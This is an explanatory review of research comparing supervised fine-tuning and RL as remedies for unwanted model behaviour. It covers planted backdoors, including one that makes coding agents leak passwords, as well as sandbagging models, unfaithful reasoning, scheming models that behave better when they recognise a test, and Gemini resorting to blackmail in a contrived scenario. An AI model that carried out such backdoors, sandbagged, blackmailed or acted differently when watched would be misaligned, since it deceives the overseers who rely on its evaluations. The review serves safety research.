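Both studies used only SFT as a remedy, so neither shows whether SFT works better than RL. In a forum discussion, SebastianP, a member of the group, said the group had not tried on-policy methods as a remedy. SebastianP guessed that these methods, and those with sparse feedback such as RL, would do much worse at removing backdoors.

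It is only a guess, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to settle on a solution close to the model it started from, and a backdoor is part of that starting model. RL would also struggle to reproduce the pirate remedy. Llama almost never talks like a pirate unless asked, so a reward for pirate speech would have almost nothing to reinforce. A judge that gave partial credit for occasional pirate words might get training started.

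DPO also failed to instil pirate speech when SebastianP trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs in which the pirate answer was preferred and the normal answer rejected. Lowering β, which makes DPO keep raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one for longer, produced some pirate speech, but also answers made up of brackets and asterisks.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing RL in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that fix software bugs, so that a particular comment in the code made the model issue a command that leaked passwords and keys. They then ran SFT on successful bug fixes, followed by GRPO, as an unsuspecting developer might. The reward was 1 for a fix that worked, partial credit for one that resembled the correct fix, and 0 for no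 fix. Neither stage contained the trigger. The table shows how often the model issued the command in 100 triggered tests.

| Size of model | After planting | After SFT | After SFT and then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor behaviour, and GRPO added almost nothing. This may not support SebastianP's guess, because GRPO always came second and could only act on what SFT had left. SFT might have removed the part of the backdoor that any training would remove, and GRPO might have done as well if it had gone first. GRPO also ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for SFT.

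The missing-trigger argument still predicts this lack of effect. The reward depended only on whether the model fixed the bug, and the model leaked nothing in the 100 matching tests without the trigger, so the reward had no leaks to act on. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's leak rate rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. That is a difference of six tests, which could easily be chance, and they say they can't explain it.

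A reward from human preferences would not obviously have helped. Zhan and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* used a preference model in its RL stage, which makes it closer to RLHF than most work in this area, and the backdoor survived that stage too.

Ordinary SFT worked far better here than on most of the Llama organisms. One possible reason is that the SFT data covered the same kind of task as the backdoor, so more of the change carried over. Planting the backdoor had also cut the share of bugs the largest model could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a backdoor may be easier to remove from a damaged model. Even so, further SFT on the same data did not remove the backdoor from the 7-billion-parameter model.

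### The price of another model's answers

Pirate training used answers from Qwen to repair Llama, and most safety examples also come from a model other than the one being trained. Researchers call training on another model's text *off-model* SFT. All off-model text is off-policy, but off-policy text can also come from the model being trained. If Llama writes pirate answers on request and then trains on them without the request, the data are off-policy even though Llama wrote them.

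The distinction matters because the damage to capabilities comes from off-model text. Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, trained a range of models on each other's answers to everyday requests. The models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics that needs long reasoning, with larger losses on harder problems.

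Qwen models also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so copying weaker teachers can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers marked half the examples "mode A" and half "mode B", and used another model's answers only in mode B. The model still reasoned as well as before in mode A, which means SFT had not simply scrambled its parameters.

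Their explanation is that the student picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and isn't good at it. For instance, Qwen uses headings and formatted equations in its mathematics, but stops after training on Llama's answers. Starting the student's solution with a few lines in its old style restored much of its performance. So did a small amount of SFT on everyday answers that the student had written before its performance dropped. RL on olympiad problems helped only some models.

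The loss is therefore shallow and easy to repair. The same group tested this on the 15 backdoors, this time in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. After pirate training, they gave it a little SFT on answers that the original, backdoored model had written without the trigger. This restored much of the lost ability and brought back little of the bad behaviour. About 320 examples seemed to be the right amount. A model with a hidden fault might pass it on through its answers, however, and the group did not test a model that was trying to do so.

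de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that the timing of such data can matter. They worked with a good behaviour instead of a bad one. The developers of a method called Model-Spec Midtraining had used SFT on answers by Claude to make a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model less inclined to protect itself at people's expense, as measured in scenarios where it could kill someone or copy itself out of its owner's control. This had cost the model some of its ability on hard science questions.

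Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests from the start preserved most of that ability and kept the good behaviour. Adding them only afterwards also restored the ability, but the good behaviour began to weaken. Another Claude model's answers to the same requests did not restore the ability at all, so the benefit came from Qwen's own writing rather than from the extra examples.

The two results seem to conflict, because later training on the model's own answers was nearly harmless in one case and harmful in the other. The amount of data may explain the difference. A few hundred examples can restore a style of reasoning, but many more may begin to undo the earlier training. This is a guess, because the behaviours also differ between the two cases.

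### Hard to plant, or poor evidence?

The replication team conclude that planting a backdoor that survives training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* led people to think. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Ordinary SFT removed the backdoors that three other groups had planted, and in the bug-fixing models it removed at least 80% of a behaviour that nobody was trying to remove. But it failed on four of the five organisms that the team built themselves, even at learning rates high enough to reduce the models' abilities somewhat. A backdoor that works only 7% of the time is also still a serious problem if it leaks passwords.

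These organisms may reveal little about faults that models acquire by themselves. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the optimiser, whether the researchers had used LoRA, and whether a chain of thought had originally preceded the training answers, all of which are details of how people plant backdoors. Interpretability researchers have a similar worry. According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, most organisms get their behaviour from SFT added after the model's main training, and recent work suggests that this may make hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

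Natural faults are probably harder to remove than planted ones, if they differ at all, though the evidence is indirect. Backdoors in the larger Llama models lasted longer when more training was used to plant them, and the cat experiment suggests that a behaviour lasts longer when it fits what the model already does. Both conditions would hold for a fault that formed over months of training.

Some natural faults could still be fragile, because good behaviour that developers instil by SFT can be fragile too. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two finished versions of the Qwen model on its own harmless answers. The version that had learned its good behaviour from SFT alone lost as much as 88% of the improvement, while the version that had first trained on documents about the principles behind the behaviour lost at most 39%. They ran each test only once, but the difference suggests that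 how and when a model learns something affects how long it lasts. The same may be true of faults, so further training might easily remove a bad habit from a late round of SFT but not one from pretraining. They also found that behaviour installed with LoRA survived about as well as behaviour installed by full-weight training, which differs from the result for the 15 backdoors.

Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after SFT on helpful, honest and harmless data, emergent misalignment can disappear from standard tests but still appear when the prompt contains certain features, which are hard to list in advance. With such a feature in the prompt, the models were as broadly misaligned as ones that had received no remedy. Other studies may therefore have found low rates of emergent misalignment after SFT partly because their test questions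 lacked the right context. If so, SFT would have hidden some of the misalignment from developers instead of removing it.

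## Do models that reason step by step stay unsafe after either method?

Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, so unwanted behaviour can appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer. On standard tests, either SFT or RL can make nearly all of these models' answers safe. The reasoning often improves much less, particularly after RL with a single safe-or-unsafe score.

Reasoning can make a model less safe. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, with the model's thinking mode on and off. On the questions about deception, its safety score was 0.71 with thinking and 0.90 without, where 1 is the best possible score. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, ranked three reasoning models as the safest. It also reports that post-training and distillation can weaken safety.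 A model's safety may therefore depend more on how developers train it to reason than on whether it reasons.

### Unsafe answers, unsafe reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. The model assumes the user has a good reason and explains how to pick the lock. This is an *unsafe answer*, the failure that most safety tests measure.

Another model works out which tool would open the lock and how to use it, then declines because the request seems suspicious. Its answer is safe, but this is *unsafe reasoning* because anyone who can read it can get the instructions.

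In *unfaithful reasoning*, the written reasoning doesn't reflect what drives the answer. Suppose a user asks which of two builders offers better value and mentions that one is a cousin. The model writes a sensible paragraph about materials and guarantees, then picks the cousin. If the user instead says the other builder is the cousin, the model writes an equally sensible paragraph and picks that one. Neither paragraph looks wrong by itself, so people can detect the fault only by changing the question and comparing the answers.

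In many released models, the reasoning is a good predictor of whether the answer will be safe. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the thinking of DeepSeek's R1 models usually determined whether they refused. In *SafeRBench* (2025), models that recognised harmful intent in their reasoning gave much less risky answers (the correlation between recognition and risk was −0.95). Training a model to give safe answers might therefore also make its reasoning safer.

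### What each method trains

In SFT, the target can include a reasoning trace and the answer, and the loss covers every token of both. If the trace has 500 tokens and the answer has 50, about 91% of the terms in the loss come from the trace.

Datasets such as SafeChain and STAR-1 typically take their reasoning traces from larger models, according to *ThinkSafe* (2026). The instructions for another dataset, R2D, require the teacher model to add a safety label after every reasoning step, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). *ThinkSafe* instead has the model being trained write its own examples, by telling it to refuse harmful requests and keeping the reasoning it produces.

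SFT on long reasoning unrelated to safety can make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues found that the original model rarely reasoned its way to answering a harmful request. SFT on answers without reasoning made this somewhat more common, and SFT on long reasoning made it substantially more common. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that a question about cyber abuse called for caution, but then treated the question as educational and wrote something close to a tutorial.

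RL that scores only the final answer still changes the reasoning, because the algorithm reinforces every token of a successful sample, including any unsafe reasoning that comes before a safe answer. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to the question about the neighbour's house. Two recognise the danger and refuse, one works out how to pick the lock and then refuses, and one gives the instructions. If the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for instructions, all three refusals get an advantage of +0.58. Training therefore reinforces the lock-picking reasoning as strongly as the reasoning that recognises the danger.

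Now suppose a judge also reads the reasoning and takes off half a point for the lock-picking details. The two good responses get an advantage of about +0.90, and the refusal with unsafe reasoning gets −0.30, so training makes that refusal less likely. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes such a reward because the safety judgments of the models it covers were better in their final answers than during their reasoning.

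### *Beyond SFT*: a small lead for RL

Jia and colleagues compared RL with SFT on three safety reasoning datasets: STAR-1, R2D-R1 and SafeChain. They tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. RL used the same prompts as STAR-1.

The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preference data built by both people and AI. This makes the experiment closer to RLHF than most in this area. The reward model scored the reasoning and the final answer together.

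AttaQ scores run from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench, a second safety test, measures the share of risky requests that the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers on hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and mathematics problems (MATH500 and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025).

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
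|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B, untouched | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 86.8 | 39.6 | 29.4 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 91.1 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untouched | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
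| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 91.7 | 60.1 | 36.0 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

RL had the best safety scores on both models, but SFT on STAR-1 came close. The choice of SFT data made a much bigger difference than the choice between SFT and RL. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT scored from 0.37 to 0.76 on AttaQ, depending on the dataset, while RL beat the best of these by 0.02. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe.

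How much reasoning ability the models lost also depended on the data. SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 by 14 points, while SFT on STAR-1 did not lower it and left the model slightly ahead of the RL-trained model on science questions. For the smaller model, RL's lead over STAR-1 on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 questions.

Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits models related to R1 because its examples came from R1. STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture and training history. Granite also had less room to improve because it started out safer, but it still finished behind the R1-distilled model.

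*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points to a mismatch between the data and the model. It adjusts the safety examples to fit the model before ordinary SFT. With STAR-1 examples on a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful outputs on one test from 17.1% to 4.8% and preserved more reasoning ability than SFT on the unadjusted examples.

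Neither safety test in *Beyond SFT* penalises needless refusals, so some of RL's larger lead on AIR-Bench could come from refusing too readily. The comparison also leaves out attempts to get around the model's safety training.

Jia and colleagues argue that RL makes the reasoning itself safer. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it may change direction. On AttaQ, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On AIME problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL. They take this to mean that RL stops the model exploring harmful ideas but lets it keep exploring mathematical ones.

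The measurement doesn't fully support that reading, because a model can be certain about a harmful next step as well as a safe one. All three versions also had to follow reasoning that the original model had written, so the test doesn't show what the repaired models would have written themselves.

### SAVeR²: safe answers without sound reasoning

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained R1-distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that grades the reasoning and the answer separately. Each cell in the table gives the share of safe answers, then the share of responses whose reasoning passed.

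| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 51%, 11% | 72%, 25% | 85%, 38% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 92%, 29% | 94%, 45% | 97%, 57% |
| SFT, RealSafe-R1 | 95%, 31% | 98%, 55% | 100%, 63% |
| PPO | 95%, 23% | 97%, 46% | 98%, 12% |
| GRPO | 93%, 27% | 99%, 27% | 100%, 41% |
| SAVeR² | 96%, 31% | 99%, 78% | 100%, 76% |

After PPO or GRPO, 93% to nearly 100% of answers were safe, but only 12% to 46% of the reasoning was sound. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers by 27 percentage points and its share of sound reasoning by less than three. After that training, at least 71% of the model's responses must have combined a safe answer with unsound reasoning. PPO made the largest model's reasoning much worse.

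SFT on STAR-1 or RealSafe-R1 data produced sounder reasoning than GRPO at every model size, and roughly matched or beat PPO. This fits the difference in training, since SFT gave the models whole safe reasoning traces to learn from. But SFT doesn't always make reasoning sounder. On the 7-billion-parameter model, another SFT method, R1-ACT, raised the share of safe answers to 86% but lowered the share of sound reasoning from 25% to 11%.

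Sun and colleagues use SFT and RL as baselines for their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other, but they did have a reason to tune both less carefully than their own. PPO's results vary so much with model size that its 12% may reflect one bad run.

A reasoning trace can fail the test without containing a harmful plan. The benchmark is about awareness of risk, and one of its categories is "risk omission", so a trace can presumably fail by overlooking a danger. For example, a trace that says "this looks illegal, so I'll decline" may fail.

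It is also unclear whether the PPO and GRPO rewards covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Sun and colleagues say these baselines used one signal for whether the response was safe, and elsewhere they describe such signals as covering both. If the judge did read the reasoning, the problem was that a single score can't show which part was responsible for it. A reward based only on the answer could work even less well.

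### A separate reward for the reasoning

SAVeR² uses SFT on 100 examples of safety reasoning, then GRPO with four rewards from GPT-4o. The rewards are for reasoning that identifies the risks, a whole response free of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and an answer that offers something useful. On the 7-billion-parameter model, removing any one of the first three rewards lowered the combined score for answers and reasoning from 78 to between 46 and 52.

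The method also mixes in ordinary reasoning problems to protect the model's abilities. When a safety update would hurt performance on those problems, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (0, 1), it changes a safety gradient of (3, −1) to (3, 0).

Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against human annotators, who agreed with its scores for the reasoning 90% of the time. They also trained a model with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. That model averaged 97.5% on two safety tests, while the judge itself averaged 72.5% on the same tests. A judge can recognise better behaviour than it produces, which gives training with a judge an advantage over SFT on the judge's own answers.

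The improvement in reasoning has limits. At 1.5 billion parameters, SAVeR² did no better than RealSafe-R1. The headline 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two other safety benchmarks exactly match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless prompts in tests of over-caution, so the two appear to be the same model. Training on harmless prompts reduced these refusals to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. By comparison, STAR-1 refused 35% and the untouched model 5%.

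The 78% figure for sound reasoning may be a little high. The same table gives each model a combined score, calculated from its answer and reasoning scores, and this model's combined score fits a reasoning score nearer 73%. That would still be well above every baseline.

A high score for reasoning is also harder to interpret if the model was trained to get one, because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

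The gap between safe answers and sound reasoning also appears beyond small research models. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 gave safe answers 99% of the time but reasoned soundly only 49% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95% and 40%. SAVeR² raised the full 671-billion-parameter R1's rate of sound reasoning from 38% to 73% and its rate of safe answers from 95% to 99%.

### SFT first, then RL

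*Beyond SFT* and *SAVeR²* both promote an RL method. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) also promotes its own method, but it usefully compares other methods too. Plain GRPO on the original model, with a reward from automatic checks, gave better protection against harmful requests than several SFT methods designed for safety. GRPO worked even better when it started from a model already trained with safety SFT.

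This agrees with *Beyond SFT* that RL can do more than SFT alone. It also suggests that the two methods work best in sequence. It doesn't contradict the SAVeR² result, because a method can be better at preventing harmful answers but worse at repairing the reasoning behind them.

### When the reasoning does not drive the answer

Sound reasoning gives little assurance of safety if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. The safe refusals in the SAVeR² experiment are a possible sign of this problem. If a model refuses a request without identifying the danger, something other than its written account of the risks must be causing the refusal. For example, it may have learned to refuse requests that contain certain words.

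*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, using a model that labels requests and responses as safe or unsafe. The model could give its label immediately or explain its reasoning first. After SFT alone, its explanations didn't consistently support accurate labels and sometimes seemed to distract from them. Adding GRPO, with a fixed rule that rewarded correct labels, made the reasoning more useful.

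Here a reward for the final result improved the reasoning, which seems to contradict SAVeR². The results differ perhaps because a hard classification takes some thought, so useful reasoning earns more reward, whereas a model can refuse an obviously harmful request without much thought. Useful reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, though. To test whether it is, researchers would have to change the reasoning or the question and see whether the answer changes as it should.

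### Repairing a reasoning model without touching its reasoning

SFT on safe reasoning traces requires someone to write or select them. Future models may reason in odd language that people can't imitate, or in internal numbers instead of words. Researchers have therefore tried training on answers alone, much as they do when they use chain-of-thought distillation to plant a backdoor.

The group that studied the 15 backdoors trained Qwen3-32B to *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose. On olympiad mathematics problems, the model reasoned about the problem type and then deliberately submitted a wrong answer. It behaved normally on everything else. The group then trained it on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model, with the reasoning section left empty, and turned reasoning back on for the test.

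This could recover close to the model's full performance. However, the group had also trained the model to solve olympiad problems properly whenever the prompt contained a password, so that they could check that it still had the ability. As with the 15 backdoors, this training made the unwanted behaviour easier to remove. The sandbagging was harder to remove when a smaller share of the examples used to train it contained the password. Success against a model trained with a large share of password examples therefore probably overstates how well the remedy would work on one that had never been trained to behave well.

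The remedy was also hard to control. When the group trained all the model's parameters, the model stopped reasoning altogether, even though they had excluded the empty reasoning from the loss. LoRA avoided this but sometimes changed the reasoning in other strange ways.

Earlier experiments with password-locked models support a similarly cautious view. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* treats the ease of unlocking these models as moderate evidence that a model would not succeed at sandbagging on tasks where developers have good data for SFT. The evidence is weaker where developers can only judge outputs and train with RL, because a real model might never show the hidden ability.

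### A misleading success

*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* compares three remedies on GPT-OSS-20B, with a system prompt instructing the model to sandbag on olympiad problems. GPT-4.1-nano again supplied the answers for SFT.

SFT with empty reasoning worked best of the three. It recovered much of the lost performance, but mainly because the model stopped following its system prompt, as the prompted model organisms did in the backdoor study. Ignoring the prompt would not restore performance in a model that sandbagged without being prompted to.

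The second remedy kept the model's own reasoning but trained the model on GPT-4.1-nano's answers. This damaged its abilities because the answers often didn't match the reasoning. In one case, the model planned to find prime numbers with a sieve, an efficient method, but the supplied program did something else. SFT on examples like this teaches a model to ignore its own plan. The damage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the conflicting examples, which they could do only because they could read the reasoning.

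They also tried RL on the reasoning. The model wrote its own chain of thought and received a higher reward when that reasoning made a supplied answer more probable. This recovered close to full performance when the supplied answers were olympiad solutions from an honest version of the same model, but developers who already had an honest version would have little need for this method. With GPT-4.1-nano's solutions, the method failed, and performance sometimes rose before suddenly falling to zero.

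Training with empty reasoning could also fail if a model behaves well when its reasoning is empty but sandbags when it can think. The researchers tried to build a model that did this, but SFT with empty reasoning removed the behaviour. They don't regard this as proof that the training would work on a model whose sandbagging was more persistent.

### Training against scheming

The best-known attempt to train better reasoning into widely used models combined SFT with RL. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce *scheming* in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A model schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share.

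The researchers wrote a set of principles against deception and covert action. SFT then taught the models to reason about these principles before acting, without the text in the prompt, and RL reinforced responses that followed them. The researchers tested the models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in an exam, in more than 180 environments unlike those in training.

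On unfamiliar tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some serious misbehaviour remained. These before-and-after figures don't show whether SFT or RL contributed more to the reduction.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test of their alignment. Schoen and colleagues altered this reasoning and found that the models took fewer covert actions when the altered text stated that they were being tested and more when it stated that they weren't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

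Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly 4% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4%, but its rate in ordinary use could be as high as 4%. The researchers could look for this problem only because the models wrote their reasoning in mostly readable English, and they warn that the check will become less reliable if future models stop doing so.

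## Which training stage sets the behaviour of a finished model?

Nearly every released model has been through both SFT and RL, as OpenAI's anti-scheming models have. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers have to test a model part-way through training or build a version that skips a stage. Two teams have done this with ordinary training pipelines and no planted fault, and both concluded that SFT largely sets the behaviour they measured. But in both cases, the later training may have included little that would change that behaviour.

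### Opinions before and after each stage

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express during post-training. They used 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. At regular points in training, they had the models answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

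A model's value on a topic is its average probability for each stance. *Drift magnitude* is the change in that average over a training stage. If the average probability of supporting immigration rises from 30% to 45%, the drift magnitude is +0.15.

The team first applied SFT to four pretrained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral stance by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. These shifts came from the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

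The team then did preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The team used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from AI and those in HH-RLHF come from people, so PPO on HH-RLHF is RLHF in the strict sense. The table shows the drift after training on UltraFeedback.

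| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Preference training usually changed the models' opinions less than SFT on WildChat did. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as minimal, but that is too strong, because SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did.

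### Weak data can look like a weak algorithm

The team suspected that the preference data were the problem. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. If 40% of both the preferred and the rejected answers support immigration, for example, the data give no basis for training a reward model to score supportive answers higher or lower than opposed ones. RL with those scores should then not change how often the model gives either.

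To test this, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They trained models with the supportive answer marked as preferred, then repeated the experiment with the labels reversed.

DPO now had a large effect. On immigration, it raised the small Llama model's support by 0.53 when support was the preferred stance. When the labels were reversed, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which it had rarely expressed after SFT. SimPO raised support by 0.15.

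PPO hardly changed the model's support in either direction (0.00 and −0.02). Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. So the data explain why DPO had looked weak, but not why PPO did.

The KL penalty may not be the whole explanation either, because PPO had raised support for immigration by 0.11 on UltraFeedback, where the pairs hardly differed in stance. Perhaps a reward model trained only on strongly supportive and strongly opposed answers gives unreliable scores to the small model's mostly neutral answers, but the team did not test this.

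The same problem can arise when developers use RLHF to remove a fault. If both answers in most pairs flatter the user, the raters' choices carry almost no information about flattery, so a failed run is not evidence that RLHF can't reduce it. Developers can easily check for this before training by measuring how often the behaviour appears in the preferred and the rejected answers.

SFT also had the advantage of going first, when the models had no settled way of answering questions. Preference training then had to change behaviour that SFT had just established. The results are only indirect evidence about removing a fault like deception, because an opinion on immigration isn't that kind of fault.

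### Gemini without the later stages

Bhatia and colleagues cite later work on Gemini as a sign that the pattern extends to safety. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), an informal Google DeepMind post, Engels, Conmy and two colleagues applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as RL.

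The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in a single-prompt ethical dilemma, and how often it noticed that it was in a test
- how often it answered harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that looked harmful
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program, with a timing script that it could not edit
- how often its reasoning and answers showed various kinds of bad behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

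The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly throughout. This surprised the team, who concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They warn against applying the finding to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also think many of the problems flagged in the user prompts are false alarms.

The post doesn't say what the later stages rewarded, so it doesn't test RLHF specifically. If the rewards had little to do with safety, skipping RL would make little difference to the safety scores. One reply to the post suggests that Google may be bad at safety RL. A company that put more effort into safety RL might get a different result.

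The same reply suggests that the tests may miss the behaviour that RL changes. This is plausible for the dilemmas, each of which is a single prompt. RL often trains models on long tasks, and a tendency to exceed instructions after an hour of work would not show up in one answer. The cheating test is closer to that kind of work, but it is only one task.

In another reply, someone asks how much of the effect comes from SFT and how much from pretraining. The experiment can't show this, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining and the team reported no scores for the pretrained models alone.

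There is some evidence that pretraining affects a finished model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that models became more misaligned when they were pretrained on more text about misaligned AI, and less misaligned when they were pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. However, researchers at OpenAI point out in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that this work did not test whether the effects survive the heavier post-training that frontier reasoning models such as Gemini receive.

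### Why deleting the bad examples did so little

The Gemini team reported in a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), that deleting the bad examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly badly, even though it is an obvious fix if SFT sets a model's behaviour.

They studied three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and some other models lack. The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. It doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents. It also sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario that offers the opportunity.

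To find the source of these traits, they compared Gemini's SFT data with the data for Olmo 3, a model that showed neither the blackmail nor the date confusion. They took 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers. One set was the original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

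Gemini 3 Flash kept the blackmail and the date confusion when it trained on Gemini's answers and mostly lost them when it trained on Olmo's. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. When it trained on Kimi's or GLM's answers, its scores also roughly followed those of the model that wrote them.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, regardless of which model had written the answers. The team did not investigate this further.

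They then looked for the answers responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They trained four models for each trait, and the results followed the same pattern.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
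|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo | Largely absent |
| Olmo | Gemini | Largely absent |
| Dropped | Gemini | Present |

Dropping the selected prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to the same prompts with Olmo's removed the trait. For dates, dropping 734 prompts leaves 9,266 Gemini answers and no examples of another way to respond to a date, so the model seems to respond in whatever way fits the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacing the answers gives it 734 examples of different behaviour. Developers who want to remove a trait from SFT data should therefore correct the bad answers instead of deleting them. However, replacement answers from another model can damage a student's reasoning.

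### What could carry a trait past the filter

The experiments weaken several explanations for the failure of filtering. Pretraining doesn't make blackmail or date confusion impossible to remove with SFT, because the same pretrained model lost both traits when it trained on other answers. The prompts alone can't be responsible for these two traits either.

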